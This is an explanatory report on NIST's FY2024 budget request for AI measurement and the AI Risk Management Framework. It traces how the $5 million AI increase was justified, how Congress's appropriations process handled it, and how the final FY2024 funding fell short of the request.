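# NIST's FY2024 budget request for trustworthy AI and the AI Risk Management Framework

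## NIST, its AI framework and how a budget request becomes money

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory and an agency of the Department of Commerce. In March 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress for $1,632 million to run NIST in FY2024, the fiscal year from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024. The request included $5 million in new money for AI standards, measurement and testing. In March 2024 Congress approved a lower total with no added money for AI, though it let NIST spend existing funds on a new AI Safety Institute for testing advanced models.

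Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her October 2023 testimony to Congress as head of NIST's AI programme, Elham Tabassi said the agency's mission was to promote US innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. That includes work on things as varied as the accuracy of airplane altimeters, the reliability of clinical measurements and the strength of encryption, all mentioned in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress*, which sets out and justifies the request.

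NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI product, fine a company or order a recall. Its guidance has effect only to the extent that companies, standards bodies and other agencies choose to use it.

### What it means to measure an AI system

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, defines AI measurement science as the study of the methods people use to assess AI systems' properties and impacts. A simple example of such a method is counting the mistakes made by a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories.

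Face recognition is a convenient case because NIST has tested it for years. In one-to-one verification, the algorithm receives two photos and decides whether they show the same person. It can go wrong in two ways, which NIST defined when it published a large study of such algorithms in December 2019. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. The tester collects pairs of photos for which the right answer is already on file, runs the algorithm, and works out two fractions:

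- False negative rate = same-person pairs the algorithm rejects ÷ all same-person pairs
- False positive rate = different-person pairs the algorithm accepts ÷ all different-person pairs

Suppose an algorithm rejects 50 of 10,000 same-person pairs and accepts 100 of 1,000,000 different-person pairs. Its false negative rate is 0.5% and its false positive rate is 0.01%. Combining the two groups gives 150 errors in 1,010,000 comparisons, or an accuracy of 99.985%, but that figure doesn't show how often the system locks out a legitimate user. Most such algorithms produce a similarity score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so neither rate means much without the other.

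Which error matters more depends on the use. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, a news report on the 2019 study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, quotes NIST's Patrick Grother on the difference. A false negative when unlocking a phone is a nuisance that a second attempt usually fixes, while a false positive in a search through many photos can put the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. NIST also broke the error rates down by group, because an algorithm can have a good average and still perform poorly for some people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page continues this work with tables of how both rates vary by age, sex and race, and warns that false negatives depend strongly on image quality. An airport with bad lighting may therefore have a higher false negative rate than the one measured in the laboratory.

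NIST had long experience testing AI systems by the time Congress took an interest in trustworthy AI. Its tests of automated fingerprint identification go back to the late 1960s, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft planning paper, reports hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of AI systems. Most measured accuracy or robustness, which is how well accuracy holds up when the data are noisy or otherwise unlike the training data. Testers can usually score both against a set of correct answers.

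### The AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) originated in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act was part of the 2021 defence authorization act, which Congress passed over a presidential veto, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The provision on NIST, the US Code's *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), gave the agency's director two years to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. It called for case studies and common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety and bias, and it barred NIST from using the framework to require particular technology products.

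NIST began with a request for information on 29 July 2021. A follow-up notice in the Federal Register, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), moved the deadline for comments to 15 September. Three workshops, a concept paper and two public drafts followed. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a little over three weeks past the two-year mark and about six weeks before the FY2024 request went to Congress.

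NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability: it does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and copes with unexpected events
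- accountability and transparency: people can find out about the system and who answers for it
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it arrives at an output and what the output means
- privacy: it protects personal information
- fairness: its makers and users keep harmful bias in check

The framework is voluntary. NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to users and to any existing laws that apply to them.

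The core of the AI Risk Management Framework is a set of outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST gives hiring as one setting an organisation might adapt the framework to. For example, an employer might want software to screen job applications.

- Govern covers the organisation itself. The employer keeps an inventory of its AI systems, decides who answers for them, trains those people, and has executives take responsibility for the risks.
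- Map means working out the context: what the software is for, which applicants it affects, what the vendor's data contain, and what happens when it errs. At the end the employer should know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure means testing the software before use and regularly afterwards, against each of the seven characteristics, and documenting the results.
- Manage means acting on the results. The employer ranks the risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and it keeps a way of switching the software off.

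The Govern function applies across the other three. NIST expects most users to map before they measure or manage, but it prescribes no fixed order and warns against treating the outcomes as a checklist. A companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome and is also voluntary. NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework. According to NIST, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan included an instruction to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

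### Measurements that nobody had yet agreed on

The measure function is the part of the framework that creates work for NIST. An employer that follows it has to evaluate the screening software for fairness, safety, privacy and explainability as well as accuracy, and much of this has no known correct answers to check against. The employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it cannot count false negatives as a face recognition tester can.

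Even with perfect records, the employer would have to choose a definition of fairness. One definition requires the software to select the same share of applicants from every group. Another requires the rates at which it rejects qualified applicants and selects unqualified ones to be the same for every group. If the groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified, software that identifies qualified applicants better than chance cannot satisfy both definitions. So the employer needs some agreement on what to measure before it can run a test.

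NIST acknowledged this in the framework, listing the "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the challenges of managing AI risk and adding that new types of measurement might be needed. It asked users to document the risks they could not measure, which is sensible but does not give them a way to measure those risks. NIST's 2021 draft paper had already described expressing a property such as bias as a mathematical objective or constraint, or devising some kind of litmus test for it. In the same draft, NIST doubted that one meaningful metric could ever cover all of AI and said it could not work through every application itself.

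If each company invented its own tests, buyers could not compare vendors' results, and vendors would have an incentive to pick flattering measures. A national measurement laboratory exists partly to supply shared methods. In the roadmap it published to accompany the framework, NIST promised to work with the wider community on tools, benchmarks, standardised methods and testbeds, which are controlled settings with data, tasks and measures for testing and comparing AI systems. NIST added that its involvement would depend "in part on resources available". Tabassi told Congress later in 2023 that NIST's current efforts were only a small portion of the research that testing trustworthy AI would require.

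The gap has persisted. Keller and colleagues write that many evaluations still do not state precisely what they measure, and in August 2026 NIST was seeking comments on a first public draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which concerns the test, evaluation, verification and validation that the AI RMF calls for. The gap explains why NIST asked Congress for money so soon after finishing the AI RMF, which was supposed to be usable as it stood. It does not settle how much the work should cost, or how much of it NIST should do rather than companies or universities.

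### From request to spending plan

A federal agency's budget starts as a request. Each agency works out its needs with its parent department and the White House budget office, and the president sends the combined proposal to Congress, normally in the first months of the calendar year. The agency's budget submission then explains how each programme would use the money. The request has no legal force, and Congress can grant, cut, exceed or ignore it.

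An authorization is a law that permits a programme and may set a spending target, but it provides no money. The 2020 AI act, which ordered the framework, also authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in FY2021, rising by about 10% a year to $85.18 million in FY2024 and $93.7 million in FY2025. These were the amounts that Congress thought reasonable when it passed the act, and later Congresses were free to disregard them.

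The money comes from an appropriation, which Congress must pass every year. The House and Senate appropriations committees each draft a bill that covers NIST together with the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the science agencies. The two drafts usually differ, sometimes by a lot, and each committee also writes a report with its own instructions. Negotiators from both chambers then agree on a single text, both chambers vote on it, and the president signs it. If this process is not finished by 1 October, Congress normally passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level, and new initiatives generally have to wait.

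The appropriations act gives NIST only a sum for each account and a few conditions. The joint explanatory statement that accompanies it details how Congress intends agencies to use the money. The statement may divide an account among programmes, set an amount for a particular activity, or name outside projects. Most of it is not binding in the way the act is, but agencies rarely defy it because the same committees will write next year's bill.

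After that, the agency draws up a spending plan showing the committees how it will divide each account among its programmes. If priorities change during the year, it can reprogram money, moving it from one purpose to another within an account, but it must tell the committees in advance about any sizeable shift. Congress can also direct an agency to start something new with money already in the account. Unless the account has grown, that leaves less money for other activities.

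### Three accounts, and what counts as an increase

NIST's regular funding comes through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories, including all of the AI work described above. Industrial Technology Services (ITS) pays for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small and medium-sized manufacturers, and Manufacturing USA, a network of public-private institutes. Construction of Research Facilities (CRF) pays for buildings and repairs, mainly at the campuses in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. NIST cannot spend money from one account on another account's purposes unless Congress allows a transfer, so an increase for manufacturing does not provide more money for AI testing.

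An account can grow or shrink through changes in its base, program increases or earmarks. The base is what it costs to continue existing programmes, including inflation. A program increase is money added to the base for new or expanded work. An earmark is money that passes through the agency's account to an outside project that a member of Congress has named. NIST calls earmarks "congressionally directed spending", or external projects, and left them out of its FY2024 request.

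| $ million | FY2023 enacted | Inflation | Earmarks removed | Program increases | FY2024 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRS | 953.0 | +35.8 | −62.5 | +68.7 | 994.9 |
| ITS | 212.0 | +1.7 | 0 | +161.2 | 374.9 |
| CRF | 462.3 | +3.5 | −332.3 | +128.6 | 262.1 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | +41.0 | −394.8 | +358.5 | 1,632.0 |

(The figures leave out one-time disaster funds and the separate money for semiconductor manufacturing. NIST's formal tables keep the previous year's earmarks in the base and then subtract them as a program decrease, which gives the same totals.)

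The request was $4.7 million, or 0.3%, above the FY2023 total in the table. NIST's *FY 2024* budget summary instead presents an increase of $358.5 million, or 29%, because it removes earmarks from the FY2023 figure and counts only the program increases. Both figures are correct, and the second is closer to what NIST itself would have gained. Earmarks made up nearly three-quarters of the construction account in FY2023, and NIST could not have used that money to repair its own laboratories. Likewise, Congress could enact an account total close to the request and still leave NIST well short if a large share of it goes to outside projects.

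## What the request asked for and the case made for it

NIST requested $1,631.968 million for FY2024, only $4.683 million more than its FY2023 total, but the request included $358.5 million of program increases. NIST made room for them by leaving out the previous year's $394.8 million of earmarks, assuming Congress added no new ones.

The request would also have cut the construction account by $200.1 million because it dropped the account's earmarks, even though it added money for repairs. It would have increased the manufacturing account by $162.9 million and raised STRS by $41.9 million to $994.948 million.

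Hill Heat's *An Overview of the Budget Proposal for the National Institute of Standards* (2023), a notice of the House hearing on the request, mixes up the net rise and the program increases. It gives the increase as $4.7 million, "or up 29 percent", but the 29% refers to the $358.5 million in program increases.

### From the total to the AI line

Manufacturing and buildings account for $289.8 million of the program increases, or 81%. The remaining $68.7 million is for STRS:

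- $20 million for critical and emerging technologies
- $20 million for cybersecurity and privacy
- $8 million for supply chains
- $5.5 million for climate measurements
- $15.2 million for four smaller items, such as investigations of building collapses and instruments for neutron research

NIST split the $20 million for critical and emerging technologies equally among AI, quantum information science, biotechnology and advanced communications, which gives AI $5 million. NIST's two-page summary, *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress*, lists only the combined figure.

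| Part of the request | $ million | The AI increase as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 1,632.0 | 0.3% |
| STRS account | 994.9 | 0.5% |
| All program increases | 358.5 | 1.4% |
| STRS program increases | 68.7 | 7.3% |
| Critical and emerging technologies | 20.0 | 25% |

AI was a small part of NIST's request, and buildings were a much larger one. In *An Overview of the Budget Proposal for the National Institute of Standards*, her written testimony for the House hearing of 10 May 2023, NIST director Laurie Locascio cited a National Academies estimate that repairing the two campuses would take at least $400 million a year for 12 years. She described a calibration service for medical radiation that was out of action because its 1964 laboratory could not control its environment, and an electronics project in Boulder that was losing at least 15% of its PhD-level staff time to power failures.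 She gave no comparable example for AI, where the loss from not having a testbed is harder to show.

### What the $5 million would buy

NIST planned to spend the AI money on new work through a body it called the NIST AI Collaborative Institute, and on more technical expertise in its laboratories. The institute would work with companies, universities and other agencies to set up testbeds for regular benchmarking and evaluation of AI systems. (A benchmark is a fixed task with data and a scoring rule, on which different systems can be compared.)

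NIST gave no design for the testbeds. Its face recognition tests are one possible model. In those tests, developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same photos and publishes the error rates. Regular testing matters because a result for one version of a system may not hold for the next. A testbed, like a laboratory, therefore has continuing costs.

It is also unclear what the AI Collaborative Institute was. In a separate passage on its recent achievements, NIST mentioned that it was about to launch a joint institute on trustworthy AI with the National Science Foundation (NSF), but it did not connect the two institutes.

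NIST promised to judge the AI increase by one measure: how many benchmarks it would evaluate on the new testbeds.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Without the increase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a weak measure because the zeros are close to true by definition. Without the money, there would be no new testbeds to run evaluations on. The zeros don't mean that NIST would otherwise have stopped testing AI. For the communications part of the same $20 million, NIST expected one to three contributions a year even without the increase.

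The figures in the other row could be yearly counts or running totals. They are probably yearly counts, because NIST labelled some of its other measures "cumulative" but not this one. Yearly counts would add up to 27 benchmarks over five years. If the figures are running totals, NIST promised 10. Either way, the target doesn't cover how many systems NIST would test, whether anyone would use the results, or whether the benchmarks would measure something hard, such as fairness, or something easy, such as classification accuracy. NIST could have met it with easy benchmarks alone and made no progress on the properties it asks organisations to measure in the AI RMF.

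The 2024 target also depended on NIST receiving money early in the year, which often does not happen. In *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2023 briefing, the acting head of NIST's programme coordination office reported that the House had approved NIST's FY2023 spending plan only at the end of May, eight months into that fiscal year (Szakal, 2023).

### Four computer scientists

The $20 million came with 43 new positions. NIST assumed that these would stand empty for a quarter of the first year on average, so it counted them as 32 full-time equivalents. Its staffing table covers all four technologies together and does not assign posts to any of them, but the job titles give some idea:

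| Job title | Positions |
|---|---|
| Public safety and advanced communications engineers | 18 |
| Biologists | 12 |
| Computer scientists | 4 |
| Administrative and technical support | 4 |
| Physicists | 2 |
| Electrical engineers | 2 |
| Programme manager | 1 |

If all four computer scientists were meant to work on AI, their combined salaries would be about $538,000 a year. Even with benefits, that is well under a fifth of the $5 million. Some of the other staff might have worked on AI too, but most of the AI money was probably meant for something other than permanent staff.

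NIST's breakdown of the $20 million by type of cost is consistent with this. Grants are the largest item at $6.8 million, followed by pay and benefits at $5.1 million and equipment at $3.2 million. NIST did not divide these amounts by technology either. If the $5 million for AI was split the same way, about a third of it would have gone to researchers outside NIST, and "increase technical expertise" would partly have meant paying for theirs.

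### No separate sum for the AI RMF

NIST did not mention the AI RMF in the pages justifying the increase. Elsewhere in the submission, it listed the framework's January 2023 release among recent accomplishments and described the framework again under AI, one of its research priorities for FY2024. Neither passage gives a funding amount for the framework.

Locascio's testimony also did not tie the $5 million to the framework. She described the framework at some length when arguing for critical and emerging technologies in general, but she said the $5 million would pay for the AI Collaborative Institute, technical expertise and testbeds.

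The $5 million request was for testing, so it is inaccurate to describe it as money for the AI RMF. Testing is related to the framework, whose measure function needs better tests. But NIST did not ask for new money to revise the framework, write guidance for particular industries or help companies apply it. Any such work would have had to come out of NIST's base funding, and NIST did not show how much of that funding it meant to use for this.

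NIST also set no performance target for resources that other people derive from the AI RMF, although it counts those derived from its older Cybersecurity Framework (189 in FY2022). The omission is understandable because the AI RMF was less than two months old, but it left Congress with no measure of whether the framework was working.

### How large $5 million was

The submission has no figure for NIST's existing AI spending to compare with the requested increase. NIST divided the $794.5 million base of its laboratory programmes into eight areas, which include cybersecurity and privacy, with $97.7 million, but not AI. It appears to have counted the AI increase under "Advanced Communications, Networks, and Scientific Data Systems", since that area was to receive $10 million of the $20 million, equal to the communications and AI shares combined.

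The figures for critical and emerging technologies as a group also differ between the two documents, evidently because they define the group differently. In its submission, NIST put the base at $137.9 million and 261 positions, which makes the $20 million an increase of 14.5%. Szakal gave a total of $229.8 million including the increase, which implies a base of $209.8 million and an increase of 9.5%.

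The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which collects figures on AI research from across the federal government, lists one part of NIST's AI spending separately. This is NIST's contribution to the National AI Research Institutes, a group of university-based centres led by the NSF. The contribution was $3 million in FY2023, and the request for FY2024 was $10 million. The $7 million rise is more than the entire $5 million increase NIST requested for AI. If both figures count money in the same way, NIST must have planned to take at least $2 million of the rise from its base funding, and more if any of the $5 million was to pay for testbeds at NIST itself.

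The 2020 AI act authorized about $7.7 million more for NIST's AI work in FY2024 than in FY2023, so NIST asked for a smaller increase than Congress had already approved in principle. Authorized amounts are often higher than what agencies request or receive, and other parts of government had the same problem. Szakal noted a "growing conversation" about activities that Congress had authorized but not funded.

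The government-wide request for AI research and development was $3,085.8 million, according to NITRD, compared with $2,949.2 million enacted for FY2023. That is an increase of $136.6 million, or 4.6%. NITRD's summary of the same budget gives an increase of 19.2%, apparently because it compares the request with the previous year's request rather than with what Congress enacted. The extra $5 million for NIST equals less than 4% of the $136.6 million. If NIST's share is a guide, the administration was asking for considerably more new money to develop and apply AI than to work out how to measure it.

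Besides the $5 million for AI, the request included $20 million in new money for cybersecurity and privacy, some of which could have helped with testing AI. The $20 million covered work on biometrics, which includes NIST's face recognition tests, and on technologies for protecting personal data. NIST did not present this work as part of its AI request, but a broad count of AI spending could include some of it.

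### The arguments for the increase

NIST and Locascio both argued that trust speeds adoption. In the submission, NIST said that its measurements of performance and reliability would accelerate the widespread use of AI. Locascio told the committee that the $5 million would help build the confidence businesses needed to take full advantage of AI. This argument is plausible because an employer that cannot tell good screening software from bad may not buy any, and a neutral test would let it choose the good software.

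However, Locascio cited no evidence that lack of trust, rather than cost or a shortage of skilled staff, held businesses back. Companies also buy plenty of software that no neutral body has tested. And testing sometimes reveals that a system does not work, which slows its adoption. That is useful to learn, but NIST was promoting testing as a way to speed adoption. Its argument would have been stronger if it had claimed that testing leads to better choices, whether or not it leads to faster ones.

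Locascio's second argument was international competition. She said other countries, particularly China and the members of the European Union, were increasing their investment in emerging technologies and aimed to dominate each of them by the end of the decade. She gave no figures, and her claim was about the technologies as a whole, so it does not show that anyone was ahead of NIST in measuring AI. The argument also fits awkwardly with NIST's AI work, since the United States gains if the EU pays for good measurement methods and shares them. In her next paragraph, she presented the EU as a partner that had drawn up a joint roadmap with NIST in 2022 on evaluation and measurement tools for trustworthy AI.

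The argument is stronger when applied to international standards. Countries that bring tested methods to a standards committee are more likely to see them adopted, and their companies then have less to change. NIST was well placed to do this because it coordinates federal agencies' work on AI standards and held the vice-chair of a working party on AI governance at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Locascio warned explicitly about China's efforts in standards bodies when she justified the $5 million for communications, but she did not do so for the AI money.

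NIST also said the planned testbeds were "consistent with" the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created. This is a reasonable point in favour of having testbeds, since it means the idea did not come from the agency that would receive the money. But NIST mentioned the report only in passing and took no cost estimate from it, so the reference does not help show whether $5 million was the right amount.

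The most striking number in the submission is a benefit-to-cost ratio of 47 to 1 for NIST research. It is an average from a series of economic impact studies that NIST itself summarises, and there are several problems with applying it to AI:

- An average can hide a lot of variation. If nine projects returned $5 for every dollar and a tenth returned $425, the average would be 47, and a typical project would still return 5. (These are invented numbers.)
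- The average describes past projects that somebody chose to study. If successful projects were likelier to be chosen, it is too high for NIST research in general.
- Past returns on research in established fields say little about the next dollar spent on AI testing, where nobody had yet agreed on what to measure.

NIST also overstated the result by describing the ratio as $47 of value "annually" for every tax dollar invested in NIST. A benefit-to-cost ratio normally compares all of a project's benefits with all of its costs, so it does not imply $47 of benefits every year. The ratio also covers research, whereas money "invested in NIST" would include spending on manufacturing programmes and air conditioning. Applied to the AI increase, a ratio of 47 to 1 would imply $235 million of benefits, but nothing in the submission supports such a figure for AI.

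Finally, NIST claimed that no other organisation, public or private, had the capability, capacity or mission to do what it does. This is convincing for the official time signal but less so for AI, because companies and universities were already building benchmarks in 2023. NIST's neutrality is probably the best reason for putting the testbeds there. NIST neither sells AI systems nor regulates them, so a developer can submit a system for testing without handing evidence to its own regulator. Locascio touched on this when she called NIST an "honest broker" in the development of standards, but she did not apply it directly to the testbeds.

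These arguments support spending some money, but none of them justifies the figure of $5 million. Four very different technologies received the same amount, which looks more like dividing up a fixed sum than estimating what each one needed. A stronger request would have included the cost of building one testbed and running it each year, and the number of systems it could handle. Congress could then have judged the effect of providing half or twice as much.

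### What the House committee wanted to know

Locascio testified to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which writes authorizations for NIST and could support the request but does not decide the agency's appropriations.

Before the hearing, the committee set out six groups of questions, which Hill Heat reproduced. One group covered NIST's role in helping industry build safe and trustworthy AI systems, and how industry had responded to the AI RMF. None of the questions was about the $5 million or the testbeds, though members were free to ask about other things. For quantum information science, by contrast, the committee planned to ask how the budget request would support US leadership.

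Locascio's written testimony partly answers the question about NIST's role by describing the framework, the OECD working party and the EU roadmap. She said much less about industry's response. She described how NIST had consulted companies and others while drafting the AI RMF, but not how many had started to use it or what they had changed as a result. She called the Cybersecurity Framework "widely used", but the AI RMF had been out for three and a half months, so there may have been little to report.

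By Szakal's briefing in June, the prospects for any increase had worsened. He noted that the recent deal to raise the federal debt ceiling froze FY2024 discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

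## What Congress provided and how it fell short

The Fiscal Responsibility Act, the debt-ceiling law of June 2023, left little room for the increases NIST had requested. According to *Science Agencies Squeezed Under Budget Caps for FY24 and FY25* (Ambrose, 2024), the Republican-controlled House agreed to raise the debt limit in exchange for caps on discretionary spending. The caps and a verbal side agreement kept non-defence spending roughly flat in FY2024 and allowed 1% growth in FY2025. The caps covered non-defence spending as a whole, so Congress could still have given NIST more by giving other agencies less.

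### Two bills and their instructions on AI

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 July 2023, and a House subcommittee approved a different one the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2024). The full House committee never took up its subcommittee's bill, so the House figures below come from a revised text that went to the House Rules Committee.

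Both bills would have cut NIST's total, to $1,447.8 million in the Senate and $1,476.9 million in the House. But both put STRS, the laboratory account, above the request:

| STRS, $ million | Total | Earmarks | Left for NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 enacted | 953.0 | 62.5 | 890.5 |
| FY2024 request | 994.9 | 0 | 994.9 |
| Senate bill | 1,021.3 | 118.8 | 902.5 |
| House bill | 1,019.9 | 118.5 | 901.4 |

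The House bill exceeded the request by $25 million and the Senate bill by $26.3 million, but without earmarks each was about $93 million below the request.

House appropriators were the more generous on AI. The House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* commended NIST for completing the AI RMF and set aside at least $15 million for AI research and measurement and at least $20 million for "Advancing Research in Critical and Emerging Technologies". The $20 million matches the increase NIST had requested for AI and three other technologies, so the House seems to have accepted that request in full.

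But the House bill would have left NIST only $10.9 million more for STRS than in FY2023, so at least $9 million of the $20 million would have had to come from other programmes. The committee withdrew support from NIST's greenhouse gas measurements, among other things, which would have freed some money. It's also unclear whether the $15 million for AI was an increase, since NIST had not published its existing AI spending. The $15 million was less than a fifth of the $85.18 million that Congress had authorized for FY2024 in the 2020 AI act.

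In *Senate Report 118-62*, the Senate Appropriations Committee provided "up to the fiscal year 2023 enacted level" to "expand" NIST's AI research and measurement work. NIST was therefore supposed to expand this work with no more money than the year before, and possibly less. The committee wanted standards, metrics and tools for training, testing and comparing AI systems, along with further work on the risk framework. It also encouraged NIST to test face recognition on more varied groups of people and in more varied settings, again for no more than the FY2023 amount.

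Elsewhere in its report, the Senate committee added $12 million for NIST's work on international standards for critical and emerging technologies. Some of that money could have gone to AI work, but the committee didn't specify how much.

### New duties during a five-month wait

Congress had not agreed on a final bill when FY2024 began on 1 October 2023. MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill* reported that stopgap laws kept the Commerce Department running at FY2023 levels, an arrangement that lasted more than five months. NIST therefore had to prepare its FY2025 budget request before it knew its FY2024 budget. In that submission, NIST (2024) described its request of $1,498.5 million as a decrease of $128.8 million from the stopgap level. In June 2024, Szakal compared the same request with the final FY2024 law and called it an increase of $38.5 million.

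NIST's AI workload grew during the wait. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave NIST 270 days to complete several tasks:

- write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content
- write a similar companion to its existing guidance on secure software development
- start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity
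- set guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave
- help make testing environments such as testbeds available

The last task resembles what NIST had wanted to do with its $5 million. The first is the kind of follow-up work on the AI RMF for which NIST had requested no new money. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so NIST had to start on all the tasks with stopgap funding. By the time the final appropriation became law, 131 of the 270 days had passed.

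The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, eight months after the budget request, so the request could not have included it. On 5 January 2024 two Republican senators, Todd Young and Michael Rounds, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell, tried to get it some money. In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to the leaders of the subcommittee that drafts NIST's budget, they asked for $10 million to establish the institute. They understood that NIST would use it to:

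- hire experts in red-teaming and in evaluating what AI systems can do
- speed up its work on testing environments
- fund joint research, including a new research centre
- support a consortium through which companies and other organisations would take part

This was twice the original AI request, for partly the same purposes. The senators called the institute "cost-effective" but didn't explain how they arrived at $10 million. Like NIST's own request, their letter gave no cost for any single item.

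### The final amounts

Biden signed the final law on 9 March 2024, with less than seven months of the fiscal year left. The enacted amounts and earmarks in the table come from NIST (2024).

| $ million | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 request | FY2024 enacted | Enacted minus request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRS | 953.0 | 994.9 | 1,080.0 | +85.1 |
| STRS without earmarks | 890.5 | 994.9 | 857.2 | −137.7 |
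| ITS (no earmarks) | 212.0 | 374.9 | 212.0 | −162.9 |
| CRF | 462.3 | 262.1 | 168.0 | −94.1 |
| CRF without earmarks | 130.0 | 262.1 | 87.8 | −174.3 |
| NIST total | 1,627.3 | 1,632.0 | 1,460.0 | −172.0 |
| NIST without earmarks | 1,232.5 | 1,632.0 | 1,157.0 | −475.0 |

After earmarks, the STRS funding left for NIST fell by $33.3 million, or 3.7%, from FY2023. The account appears to have grown by 13% because its earmarks rose from $62.5 million to $222.8 million. Either chamber's bill would have left NIST about $45 million more. The final earmarks were close to the House and Senate lists combined ($237.3 million), which suggests that the negotiators kept most of both.

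The STRS shortfall of $137.7 million has three parts. Congress provided none of the $68.7 million in program increases, which included $5 million for AI. It did not cover the $35.8 million that NIST said it needed for inflation, and it cut the account by a further $33.3 million. Even without the requested increases, NIST would have been about $69 million short of the cost of continuing its existing programmes.

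Within STRS, funding for NIST's laboratory programmes fell 2.6%, from $763.3 million to $743.5 million. Funding for standards coordination and special programmes, a smaller part of the account, fell 12% excluding earmarks.

NIST's own facilities fared worse, receiving $87.8 million, a third less than in FY2023 and a third of what NIST had requested. Szakal reported that $54.6 million of this would go to recurring annual costs, leaving about $33 million for everything else, against a maintenance backlog of over $1 billion. Nearly half of the construction account went to outside projects. In the Senate bill, these included an aerospace training hub at Kansas State University and an aquaculture centre in Maine.

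NIST would not necessarily have received the $303 million if Congress had funded no earmarks, because members might have spent it on other agencies or on earmarks in other accounts.

### Why reports of the cut range from 6% to 12%

The size of NIST's overall cut depends on whether the FY2023 figure includes earmarks and whether it includes a supplemental appropriation (money Congress adds outside an agency's regular budget).

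| What the comparison includes | FY2023, $ million | FY2024, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget without earmarks | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | −6.1% |
| The same, plus $27 million supplemental in FY2023 | 1,259.5 | 1,157.0 | −8.1% |
| Regular budget with earmarks | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −10.3% |
| The same, plus $27 million supplemental in FY2023 | 1,654.3 | 1,460.0 | −11.7% |

FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reported a cut of "nearly 12%". The FY2023 base for that figure is almost certainly $1,654 million, which includes both earmarks and the $27 million. Hourihan (2023) calculated that total in *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*, a Federation of American Scientists paper. *Congress Falls Short on FY24 R&D Budget Goals*, from the engineering society ASME, gives a cut of 8.1%, which fits a base that includes the $27 million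 but not earmarks.

Ambrose also put the cut at 8% and said it reversed about half of the previous year's 18% increase. NIST's budget without earmarks was $1,066.9 million in FY2022. It rose 18% in FY2023 with the $27 million included and 15.5% without it, so Ambrose must have included it too.

This treatment of the supplemental money is somewhat arbitrary. The Congressional Research Service lists $67 million of it for NIST in FY2023, with $27 million for ITS and $40 million for STRS. Hourihan counted only the $27 million, which he described as funding for activities under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. Counting all $67 million would make the cut 11% without earmarks and 14% with them.

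These percentages are poor measures of AI funding because the $27 million went to the manufacturing account and much of the cut fell on buildings. The most relevant figure for NIST's AI work is the 3.7% fall in STRS without earmarks, or 7.5% compared with FY2023 plus inflation.

### Permission to spend, without new money

The joint explanatory statement for the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* contains three instructions to NIST that bear on AI, each worded differently. Under section 4 of the act, the statement has the same effect on the allocation of funds as one from a formal House–Senate conference.

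Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" the FY2023 level on its AI research and measurement. This was better than the Senate committee's "up to" wording because it set a minimum rather than a maximum. But NIST could comply by spending the same amount as in FY2023, which would pay for less work after inflation.

Congress "encouraged" NIST to increase its support for the four critical and emerging technologies. The House had proposed $20 million for this area and the Senate had proposed $12 million for standards work, but the final text included neither amount. NIST could increase its support only by cutting something else, and it faced no penalty for not doing so.

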